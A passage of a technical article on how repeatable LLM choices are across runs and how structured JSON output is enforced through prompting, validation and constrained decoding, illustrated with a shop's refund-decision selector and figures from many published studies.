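The formula also shows how much repeatability developers lose when they can't set the temperature. If the three options have logits of 2, 4 and 1, as in the earlier refund example, two runs agree 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96% of the time at 0.5.

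A short test can easily miss variation in a selector's choices. A selector that returns B 90% of the time will give ten Bs in about a third of ten-run tests. Ten identical answers can't rule out, at the usual 5% level, that a quarter of runs would return something else. Ruling out a rate as low as 1% takes about 300 identical answers.

Developers who can't lower the temperature can ask the model three times and take the majority answer. With the probabilities above, B wins 97.2% of these votes, and two votes agree about 94.5% of the time, but each vote costs three times as much as a single request. Developers can also store the first answer and return it for every identical request, which guarantees the same choice each time but also repeats any mistake in it.

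### What happened at temperature zero

When temperature zero was still widely available, it didn't make hosted models repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues published an early systematic test in 2024, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. For each set, they measured how many questions got the same answer choice in all ten runs, and how many got exactly the same text.

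Answers were often much more repeatable than the text containing them. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of logic puzzles about the order of three objects, but its text was identical on only 36.8%. On questions that asked for a humorous edit of a film or band name, the figures were 95.2% and zero. A program that reads only the choice would therefore get nearly repeatable results on these tasks.

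On harder questions the choice changed too. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college maths questions. Requiring all ten runs to agree is a strict standard. If the questions were all alike, 50% on this measure would mean that two runs agree about 87% of the time. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 7% on this measure with the same questions. It got 75% of them right in at least one run and 3% right in every run.

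The hosting seems to cause the variation. Atil and colleagues also ran the smaller Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, and its output was the same each time. They found that longer answers were less stable. Both findings fit the later work on batching.

Their exact percentages may be slightly off, because the program that extracted the answers relied on many hand-written rules, and a few apparent changes of answer may be extraction errors. The reported figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the film and band questions, 97.2% identical text but only 95.6% identical answers, are impossible because identical texts should always yield identical answers.

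A later test found that hosted models ranged from fully repeatable to not repeatable at all. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked models at temperature zero to program a priority queue, a data structure that returns the most urgent item first. When they wrote it in Python along with their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each returned the same file 50 times out of 50. Mistral Medium returned 50 different files, all of which passed their tests.

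Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the program per experiment, all of them correct, with differences in such things as variable names and comments. Jacopin concludes that this kind of variation is independent of quality, but Mistral Medium, when asked for the same program in Rust, again wrote 50 different files, and only 31 of them compiled. Each model and task therefore has to be tested to see whether varying text is harmless.

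No one can repeat these experiments on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, because the experiments depend on a setting that those services don't allow. For such models, the relevant measurements come from repeated runs with ordinary sampling.

### Repeated runs with ordinary sampling

The most detailed of these studies, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), had six models from 2024 and 2025 attempt each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding a colleague's address and sending an email, and looking for a free hour in a calendar. The models called ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model or its server. The study has no runs at temperature zero, so it can't separate those two causes.

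The first measure compares which tools the model called and in what order. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from one. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another searches all contacts and sends an email, the two-item lists differ by one replacement, so their similarity is 0.5. The average similarity across models and tasks was 0.87.

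The second measure compares the arguments, which are the values the model filled in for each tool. It divides the number of field-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. This ratio averaged 0.69. The final message to the user was identical in less than 5% of cases.

The argument score is hard to interpret for a selector because it treats every field alike. If two refund decisions both contain choice B and rule R2 but word the reason differently, they share two of the four distinct field-value pairs and score 0.5, though the difference is harmless. If the rule and reason match but one run chose B and the other C, the score is also 0.5, though this difference costs the customer money. A shop that wants to measure how often its decisions agree should compare only the `choice` field.

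Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered both scores. Argument consistency was 0.52, against 0.72 for clearly specified tasks, and tool similarity was 0.79, against 0.89. Some of this drop is expected, because ambiguous tasks had several valid approaches. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify the task before they switch models, reasoning that ambiguity had the stronger effect on arguments. But this compares a difference between averages, in standard deviations, with a share of variation explained, which is a different scale. On the same scale, ambiguity and the choice of model each explain about 8% of the variation in argument consistency. The evidence for an effect of ambiguity is stronger, because the differences between models could be due to chance.

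The models did differ in how consistently they chose tools. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 on tool similarity, well below the other five models, which ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. It used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences in ten runs of the same task.

Models succeeded more often on tasks where their tool sequences were similar from run to run. Where a model's similarity on a task was at least 0.90, it completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% below that. Argument consistency had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan therefore suggests using low tool similarity as a warning sign, since measuring it requires no answer key. However, some of the link comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the model had called every required tool, so skipping one lowered both the similarity and the success rate. Harder tasks may also have reduced both. The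 correlation was modest, at 0.32, which is enough to help decide what a person should review first but not to replace the review.

### Agreement and correctness

The agreement formula does not account for the right answer, so the selector described earlier, which overlooks R2 and refuses store credit on every run, scores 100%.

In Atil and colleagues' tests with worked examples, models that were more accurate on a set of questions also tended to be more repeatable on it. But on two sets, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more repeatable than GPT-4o and much less accurate.

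| Questions | Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| College maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0% | 38.0% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| Professional accounting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.1% | 50.9% |
| Professional accounting | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 74.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs on 91.1% of the accounting questions. That answer was right on 48.9% of the questions and wrong on 42.2%. A developer who chose between the two models by repeatability alone would have picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the less accurate one.

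Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it limits how accurate the selector can be when only one option is right. Agreement is the sum of the options' squared probabilities, so the right option's probability can't exceed the square root of the agreement. An agreement of 82% means the selector is right at most about 90% of the time, but it doesn't set a minimum.

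## How is an answer forced into valid JSON, and where does the guarantee end?

A repeatable choice helps only if the payment software can read it. Developers can describe the format in the prompt, check each output with ordinary code and retry if it fails, or use constrained decoding to block invalid tokens.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model for JSON, which works often but not reliably. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges of other models' answers. In the format test, each model assessed 15 texts and had to return a verdict with an explanation. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters included the requested JSON object in their output, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. The researchers dropped seven models because fewer than 90% of their responses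 contained valid JSON.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model than those seven, sometimes left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in field names. The researchers rewrote their parser to accept these errors. A tolerant parser can also find the JSON object after an opening like "Here is the decision:", but a developer has to foresee each kind of error.

Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026), in *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, had models turn scanned pages of old German sales catalogues into JSON. This was harder than the refund decision, since an average page listed nine lots and the schema had 13 fields for each. Larger models on hosted services could produce valid JSON from the prompt alone. The team also ran two compressed models, one with 35 billion parameters, on its own computer. Compressed models store their weights with fewer bits so that they fit on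 cheaper hardware. Neither produced any valid JSON from the prompt alone, but constrained decoding made both usable.

Training also helps models follow a schema. According to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40% on OpenAI's test of complicated schemas. OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-4o to understand such schemas, and it scored 93%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 requests a day would still get about 700 unusable answers.

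### Checking and retrying

A validator is ordinary code that accepts or rejects a model's output by fixed rules. If it rejects an output, the shop's software can send the request again. Suppose each attempt is valid with probability *v*, independently of the others. Then

P(all *k* attempts fail) = (1 − *v*)<sup>*k*</sup>

and the software needs 1/*v* attempts on average if it keeps going until one succeeds. With *v* at 93%, three attempts all fail about once in 2,900 requests, and the average is 1.08 attempts. With the compressed models in the catalogue test, *v* was zero, so retrying would never have helped.

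The attempts are also less independent than the formula requires. Under greedy decoding, a repeated request usually produces nearly the same text, and so the same error. Developers can avoid this by adding the validator's error message to the second request, which changes the prompt.

OpenAI's older JSON mode produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema, so `{"decision":"store credit"}` would pass even though the payment software needs a field called `choice`. *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's current guide, recommends validating the mode's output and possibly retrying. If nothing in the prompt asks for JSON, the model may also write blank space until it reaches the token limit, which the format permits because JSON allows any amount of space between elements.

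### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of catching them afterwards. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites examples of the technique from 2019 onwards, but many current tools build on the version in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023). Willard and Louf released it in Outlines, an open-source library that OpenAI later named as an inspiration for its own system.

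Checking every token against the schema at every step would be slow, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Willard and Louf therefore do most of this work before the model writes anything. Their software turns the format into a finite-state machine, a set of states with a rule for which state follows each character. One state might mean "the value of `choice` comes next". The software then builds an index of the tokens permitted in each state.

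*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the exact condition. A state is live if some sequence of characters leads from it to a complete, valid output, and dead if none does. Let *δ*\*(*q*, *w*) be the state that the machine reaches from state *q* after reading all the characters of token *w*. The set of permitted tokens is then

*A*(*q*) = { *w* : *δ*\*(*q*, *w*) is live }

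At each step, the model computes its logits as usual. The software looks up the current state, sets the probability of every token outside *A*(*q*) to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. At temperature *T*, a permitted token *i* gets the probability

*p′<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *A*(*q*)</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Each permitted token's new probability is its old probability divided by the total probability of all permitted tokens. The software draws a token, moves the state machine to its new state and repeats the process. It permits the token that ends the output only once the JSON object is complete.

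In the refund example, the steps look like this if the software allows no optional spaces and the vocabulary has these pieces as tokens.

| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"` |
| `{"` | `choice` |
| `{"choice` | `":"` |
| `{"choice":"` | `A`, `B` or `C` |
| `{"choice":"B` | `","` |

The output can no longer start with "Here is the decision:" because the first character must be an opening brace. The model has no real choice until the fifth row. Suppose its most likely continuation there is "Store credit" instead of the letter B.

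| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `Store` | 40% | 0% |
| `B` | 36% | 72% |
| `C` | 12% | 24% |
| `A` | 2% | 4% |
| All others | 10% | 0% |

The permitted tokens had 50% between them, so each one's probability doubles. Greedy decoding now writes `B` instead of `Store`. The 40% from `Store` is shared among all three letters rather than going to B alone, which is one way forcing the format can affect the choice. Blocking leaves the gap between the logits of B and C unchanged, so a near-tie can still flip with server load.

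A real vocabulary might also contain a single token that combines the letter B and its closing quotation mark. The index permits this token because it leads to the same valid object. The index blocks `Bo`, the start of "Both", because no valid object continues that way.

Where only one token is possible, the software can write it without running the model. Guidance does this for a whole decision if its `select` function receives only one option. In Geng and colleagues' tests on schemas for function calls, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Outlines took 30.3, plus about 3.5 seconds to process each schema.

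A finite-state machine can't handle objects with unlimited nesting, because it has a fixed number of states and can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. OpenAI therefore converts schemas into a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. Willard and Louf's method also extends to such grammars. The refund schema has only one level, so either approach works.

### How much of a schema the software enforces

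JSON Schema has dozens of features, and constrained decoding guarantees only the ones that the software implements. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real projects and tried six systems on them. They ran the open-source ones with a small Llama model of one billion parameters and allowed 40 seconds to process a schema and 40 more to write the output. These are the shares of schemas for which the output was valid:

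| Schemas | Prompt only | Outlines | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 29% | 52% | 69% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 3% | 28% | 41% |

Outlines did worse than plain prompting on the harder sets mainly because it ran out of time. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so Guidance's lead deserves some caution. OpenAI's service accepted 89% of the function-call schemas but only 9% of the hard ones. On both sets, every output for an accepted schema was valid.

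The researchers also ran the open-source systems on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to process a schema in only three categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one object that the schema forbids. Guidance had processing errors in 25 categories and allowed a forbidden object in one. A developer notices a rejected schema at once, but may not notice that the software is ignoring one of the schema's rules until the model breaks that rule.

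Some hosts document gaps in the guarantee. Databricks' *Structured outputs* gives a limit of 64 keys per schema and warns that the service doesn't enforce rules on the length or size of lists and objects.

### Where the providers' guarantees end

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises output that always fits the schema, but lists exceptions. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic still charges for the response, which arrives with status code 200. That code normally means success, so software has to check the stop reason before parsing the text. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field.

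The shop's `reason` field could cause a refusal, though the refund request itself seems unlikely to. Anthropic warns that asking for the model's step-by-step thinking in a field may cause a refusal, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

**Running out of tokens** also breaks the format. Constrained decoding ensures that the text so far can still become a valid object, but not that the model finishes it before reaching the token limit. With a low limit, the shop might receive `{"choice":"B","rule_id":"R2","reason":"The order is`, which no JSON parser accepts. Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit. A free-text field can also go on indefinitely if the schema permits any string. Zinnen and colleagues had to tell Gemini models to ignore the dotted lines in their catalogues, because the models copied dots until the request timed out. OpenAI says its content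 filter can also stop an output partway through.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee the **capitalisation** of permitted values, and a mismatch causes no error message. Claude may capitalise a value differently from the list, usually in the first letter of a word after a space. The shop's one-letter labels are fairly safe, but if they were "Full refund" and "Store credit", Claude might return "Store Credit", and software looking for an exact match would find none. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values.

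**Schema rules** differ between providers, which all support only part of JSON Schema. Google's *Structured outputs* allows some rules that Anthropic rejects.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a number have a minimum and maximum? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a field be optional? | Yes, up to 24 | No, but it can be null | Yes |
| Published size limits | 16 fields with alternative types; 180 seconds to process | 5,000 fields; 10 levels; 1,000 listed values | None; may reject large or deeply nested schemas |

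Anthropic applies its limits to all the schemas in a request together, and also has internal limits that it doesn't publish. A Google customer complained in *Please document allowed schema complexity* that Google's vague wording forces developers to find the limit by trial and error.

These differences affect even simple selectors. LlamaIndex's toy router had two data sources but accepted any integer as its choice. On Claude, a developer can't fix that by setting a maximum but can list 1 and 2 as the only permitted values. A company with more than 1,000 cost centres can't list all their IDs in one OpenAI schema, so it would have to narrow the list first.

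Anthropic also puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If the shop made `choice` optional and `reason` required, Claude would write the reason first. When the feature is on, Anthropic also adds an instruction describing the format to the prompt.

The constraints apply only to Claude's final answer. Claude writes its reasoning first, without constraints, so it may already have chosen an option before the software blocks any token.

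Some accounts don't have the feature, even with a model that supports it. According to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock offers it only through an older way of connecting to Claude, for Opus 4.6 and certain earlier or smaller models. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* states that an organisation's policy settings block it by default, so an administrator has to allow it.

Anthropic stores processed schemas separately from messages and without the same privacy protections, so it forbids customers from putting patients' health information in a schema. A hospital that uses a selector to match messages to patients therefore can't list the patients' names as permitted values.

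### When the schema is large

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger outputs than a refund decision. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to extract data from 35 PDF documents under five schemas. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts gave valid output. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty responses and 31 had a comma before a closing bracket, which JSON forbids. Another 20 occurred because Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

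The researchers then repeated the test with the providers' own constrained modes. These should have prevented the stray commas, but the number of valid outputs fell by 30, to 77. A 31-field résumé schema accounted for 26 of the lost outputs. The models had filled it in correctly in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt, but all three providers rejected the schema in constrained mode. The other four schemas produced 81 valid outputs with prompting and 77 with constraints. A 369-field schema for company financial reports produced no valid output either way.

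Valid outputs often contained wrong values. In the prompted test, 72.9% of the fields in valid outputs were right. For sports results, 27 of 30 attempts produced valid output, but only 12.5% of the fields passed, partly because the scoring was strict about long lists of athletes.

The constrained modes raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements, while GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. An invalid output counted as wrong in every field, so these figures combine format errors with wrong values. With only ten credit agreements, one invalid output lowers the score by ten percentage points.

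Ferguson and colleagues offer two explanations. The more plausible one is that constrained decoding makes the model write every required field, so it may reach the token limit before the object is complete, whereas a model writing freely can skip fields when it runs short of tokens. The other is that keeping to the format may use up some of the model's capacity for reading the document. That doesn't fit the mechanism well, because separate software keeps track of the format and the model does no extra work for it.

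The models in this test are about a year old, and the results provide little evidence about a schema with three short fields. But they show that a developer should submit a new schema to the provider before building on it.

### When no option fits

For the refund selector, listing the permitted values of `choice` guarantees that a completed answer contains A, B or C, but not that the letter is right or even matches the rule. A schema that lists the three permitted pairs (A with R1, B with R2 and C with R3) would prevent a mismatch, but the selector could still pick the wrong pair.

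The list also takes away the model's chance to object. Suppose a customer gives no purchase date and the database doesn't have one. Left to write freely, the model would put 95% of its probability on words such as "Unknown" or "Cannot", 3% on B and 1% each on A and C. Constrained decoding removes the 95% and divides the remaining 5% by 0.05:

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
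| `A` | 1% | 20% |
| `B` | 3% | 60% |
| `C` | 1% | 20% |
| Words that decline to choose | 95% | 0% |

The shop gets a well-formed decision, probably for store credit, that looks like any other. The model can still write in the `reason` field that the date is missing, but the payment software doesn't read that field. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it will still try to follow the schema.

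The remedy is to allow "none of these" as an answer. One of Google's sample schemas sorts spam into phishing, scams, unsolicited promotion and "other". Jördening's station matcher stopped returning the wrong city once "none" was on its list. The shop could add option D, "Not enough information", explain in the prompt when to use it, and send those cases to an employee. It would also have to add a value such as "none" to `rule_id`, because otherwise the selector would have to cite R1, R2 or R3 even when it answered D.

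## Does forcing the format change which option the model picks?

Adding "none of these" to the list helps when no option fits. Constrained decoding can also change the choice even when the right option is on the list, because the software blocks tokens one step at a time without looking ahead to the complete answer.

### How blocking tokens can favour the wrong option

Suppose the shop replaces its letters with three permitted phrases, "Refund in full", "Store credit" and "No payment". For the 34-day-old order, the model would start with "Refund" 60% of the time and "Store" 40%. After "Refund", it would usually write "Refund as store credit", which is the right decision but not a permitted phrase. It would write "Refund in full" only 10% of the time. After "Store", it would write "Store credit" 90% of the time.

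The software permits both openings because each can lead to a valid value. If the model generates "Refund", the software then blocks "as", leaving only "in full". The shop now pays a full refund on 60% of runs, compared with 6% if the model could write freely.

| First token | Probability | Valid share of its continuations | Probability of a valid output | Share of all valid outputs | Share with blocking |
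|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Refund` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| `Store` | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

In general, let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of the opening that leads to option *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the share of its continuations that are valid. The option's share of complete valid outputs is

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f<sub>j</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

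Blocking uses only *f<sub>i</sub>* and leaves out the *v* terms. Greedy decoding doesn't help, since it takes "Refund" every time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that drawing exactly from the valid outputs is impractical for long texts, so researchers have developed approximations. With only three options, software can compare the total log-probabilities of the complete phrases instead.

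Short labels avoid most of the problem. After A, B or C, the model is almost certain to close the quotation marks, so the *v* terms are nearly equal and almost cancel out. If they were 0.97 and 0.99 in the example above, the first option's share would be 59.5% instead of 60%.

Labels don't help if the model is likely to write something else. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, point out that blocking distorts the output when valid continuations have a low probability. They analyse this distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of *Z*, blocking the rest moves the distribution by −ln *Z*. That is 0.01 when *Z* is 99%, but 3.0 when *Z* is 5%, as it was for the customer with no purchase date. A prompt that lists the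 labels and asks for one of them keeps *Z* high.

### The argument over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

This mechanism shows that the format can change a choice, but not how often it does. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in ordinary language, in a format requested in the prompt, or in a JSON mode. On the reasoning tasks, the models usually did worst in JSON mode.

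One of those tasks was to join the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on it in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In every JSON-mode response, the model put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so it answered before writing out any reasoning.

On classification tasks, however, which are closer to what a selector does, JSON mode often matched or beat the other methods. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly with it at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced errors.

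In one of the largest losses, Claude 3 Haiku's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON in general to 23.4% when it also specified the fields. Parsing errors probably explain much of that drop, since 60% of the model's JSON answers had them. But GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing errors.

The company behind Outlines, .txt, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt objected that the prompts for the two conditions were unequal. One prompt for the JSON condition included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts, added an example in the right format and ran Llama-3-8B again.

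| Task | Ordinary output | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small, and .txt has an interest in the result. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions. The criticism of the prompts is better supported. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports further mistakes in them. Some had instructions to pick one of four choices but listed seven, and the worked examples for a puzzle about swapped objects came from an unrelated task.

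Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer service, which enforces a schema. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with ordinary-language answers on the maths problems, 1.1 points lower on shuffled objects, and 3.0 points higher on last letters. All three differences are smaller than the variation between differently worded prompts.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched only the format enforcement on and off. They tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in one of four formats, including JSON. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. The request alone therefore caused most of the loss. There was a statistically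 significant change in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the request was enough to produce it.

Many more individual answers changed than the averages suggest. About 24% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in free text came out wrong when the prompt asked for a format. That alone would lower accuracy by about 15 points, but accuracy fell by only about four, so enough answers must have gone from wrong to right to add back roughly 11 points. Some of these answers might also have changed if the model had answered in free text again.

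Three newer hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format, and little or none when JSON was enforced. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model was trained with enforced JSON but not enforced XML.

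Other work from 2026 also finds that enforcement has little effect on content in larger models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models fill in JSON objects from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Every model produced schema-valid output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. One model wrote "25 to 35" when the source gave a product's target age range as 15 to 35, an error no schema check would catch.

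The researchers repeated the test with the format enforced for three models on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Invalid outputs scored zero, so part of this change came from a difference in how many outputs were valid.

| Model | Valid output, without and with enforcement | Correct values, without and with enforcement | Correct values per valid output, without and with enforcement |
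|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 95.6% | 23.7%, 27.0% | 27.6%, 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3%, 86.9% | 19.0%, 21.2% | 24.6%, 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9%, 80.8% | 18.0%, 17.3% | 20.7%, 21.4% |

The last column shows the correct values divided by the share of valid outputs, and it barely changes. Enforcement mainly changed how many objects the software could read. The test was small and was run by a company that sells one of the 21 models. Reasoning was turned off wherever the provider allowed it.

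### Why small models give conflicting results

Enforcement has larger effects on small models, in both directions. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured the accuracy that a model loses when software enforces a format on the same problems:

Tax = max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement)

The formula counts a gain as zero, so it can show harm but not benefit. In the main test, three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short problems. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Some of the right answers given without enforcement were in invalid JSON, and enforcing the schema led to more wrong answers in valid JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate, which the formula records as a tax of zero.

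A test with calendar requests rules out parsing as the cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn each of 200 requests into an object with a date, a time, a duration, an attendee and a topic. Its output was always valid, with or without enforcement, but the share of correct objects fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. In one case the customer asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes.

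All 104 wrong objects had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. This looks more like a fault in how this model and decoder handled one number than a general loss of ability. The schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards, so it did not reject the wrong durations. A list of permitted durations would at least have excluded implausible ones.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that forcing the format raised content scores for four of five models. The fifth had no room to improve. The models, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, completed 14 tasks without constraints and with each of two programs that force the output format, Outlines and XGrammar. Both programs made every output valid. With XGrammar, the content score of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.77 to 0.99. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, but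 gave the right values when forced to write numbers.

With only 14 tasks, each task changes the validity rate by seven points. Enforcing the schema also couldn't add requests that the model left out. One task called for a web search and an email, but the smallest model always requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Llama-3.2-1B requested both and received full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

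The steepest drop was in a much larger model. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, compared plain JSON with a provider's JSON mode and with TOON, a more compact way of writing the same data. With JSON mode on, the first-try accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy rose from 0% to 75.0%, and accuracy hardly changed for most of the 21 models.

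These percentages come from only four tasks, each run ten times at temperature zero, so the drop for Hermes amounts to failing about two more tasks. When the software sent errors back for up to three repair attempts, Hermes completed every task in JSON mode, compared with 92.5% in plain JSON. Hermes could evidently do the tasks and correct its first answers when given the error messages.

**The size of the schema** explains some of the disagreement. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and described the JSON format in the prompt but did not enforce it token by token. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86.0% in free text, 90.3% with one reasoning field and an answer field, and 55.3% with a long nested schema that asked for known values, an approach and a check on each step. This fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that the same model lost no accuracy with simple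 schemas.

Much of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token limit, which cut short 49% of its answers under the long schema. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it scored in free text in that experiment. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit but still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and raising the limit didn't help. Fan argues that producing the format and solving the problem compete for the model's limited capacity, which would explain why a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about 89% either way.

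A later check weakens the evidence that Sonnet resists format effects. When Fan reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its results in free text and with shorter schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the hosted service, but since only the longest format was affected, anyone using that service would still get different results depending on the format.

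**Serving software** can also affect accuracy. Ray's results for the Qwen models were similar in vLLM and SGLang, but SmolLM2's accuracy differed between the two. A developer who switches serving software therefore needs to test the schema again, even if the model is the same.

The refund selector has little in common with the worst of these cases, because its schema has three short fields, two of them holding a label from a list, and the answer takes one comparison. The risk is higher if the shop runs a very small model on its own computer or adds a field for every fact the model should consider.

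### Writing the reason before or after the choice

A model can use only what it has already written. If *x* is the prompt, *c* the choice and *r* the reason, the two orders work like this:

Choice first: P(*c* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *c*)

Reason first: P(*r* | *x*) × P(*c* | *x*, *r*)

In the first line, the choice depends only on the prompt and the reason has to follow from the choice, while in the second the reason can inform the choice. Once the shop's selector has written "The order is 34 days old, which is between day 31 and day 60", B is nearly certain. With `choice` first, the model has to make that comparison internally before it writes the option's letter.

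A schema with no reason field gives the model no visible room to work through a problem before answering. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17.0% on the maths problems with only an answer field and 58.7% with a reasoning field added. A forced function call, which also left no visible room for working, cut GPT-4o mini's score from 60% in free text to 10%.

Reversing the order of two fields has a smaller effect on easier decisions. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave models evidence and claims from a set of 500, and had them return JSON containing a true-or-false verdict and a short justification.

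| Model | Accuracy with verdict first | Accuracy with justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of this size could be due to chance. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell to 71.9%, often because the model switched away from a correct verdict it had reached early.

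A bad reason can therefore lead the model to a wrong choice if it comes first. Devasier had LLaDA write justifications for wrong verdicts, then hid the verdicts and asked the model for new ones. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications. If the refund selector begins by miscounting the days, it will probably choose the option that fits the miscount.

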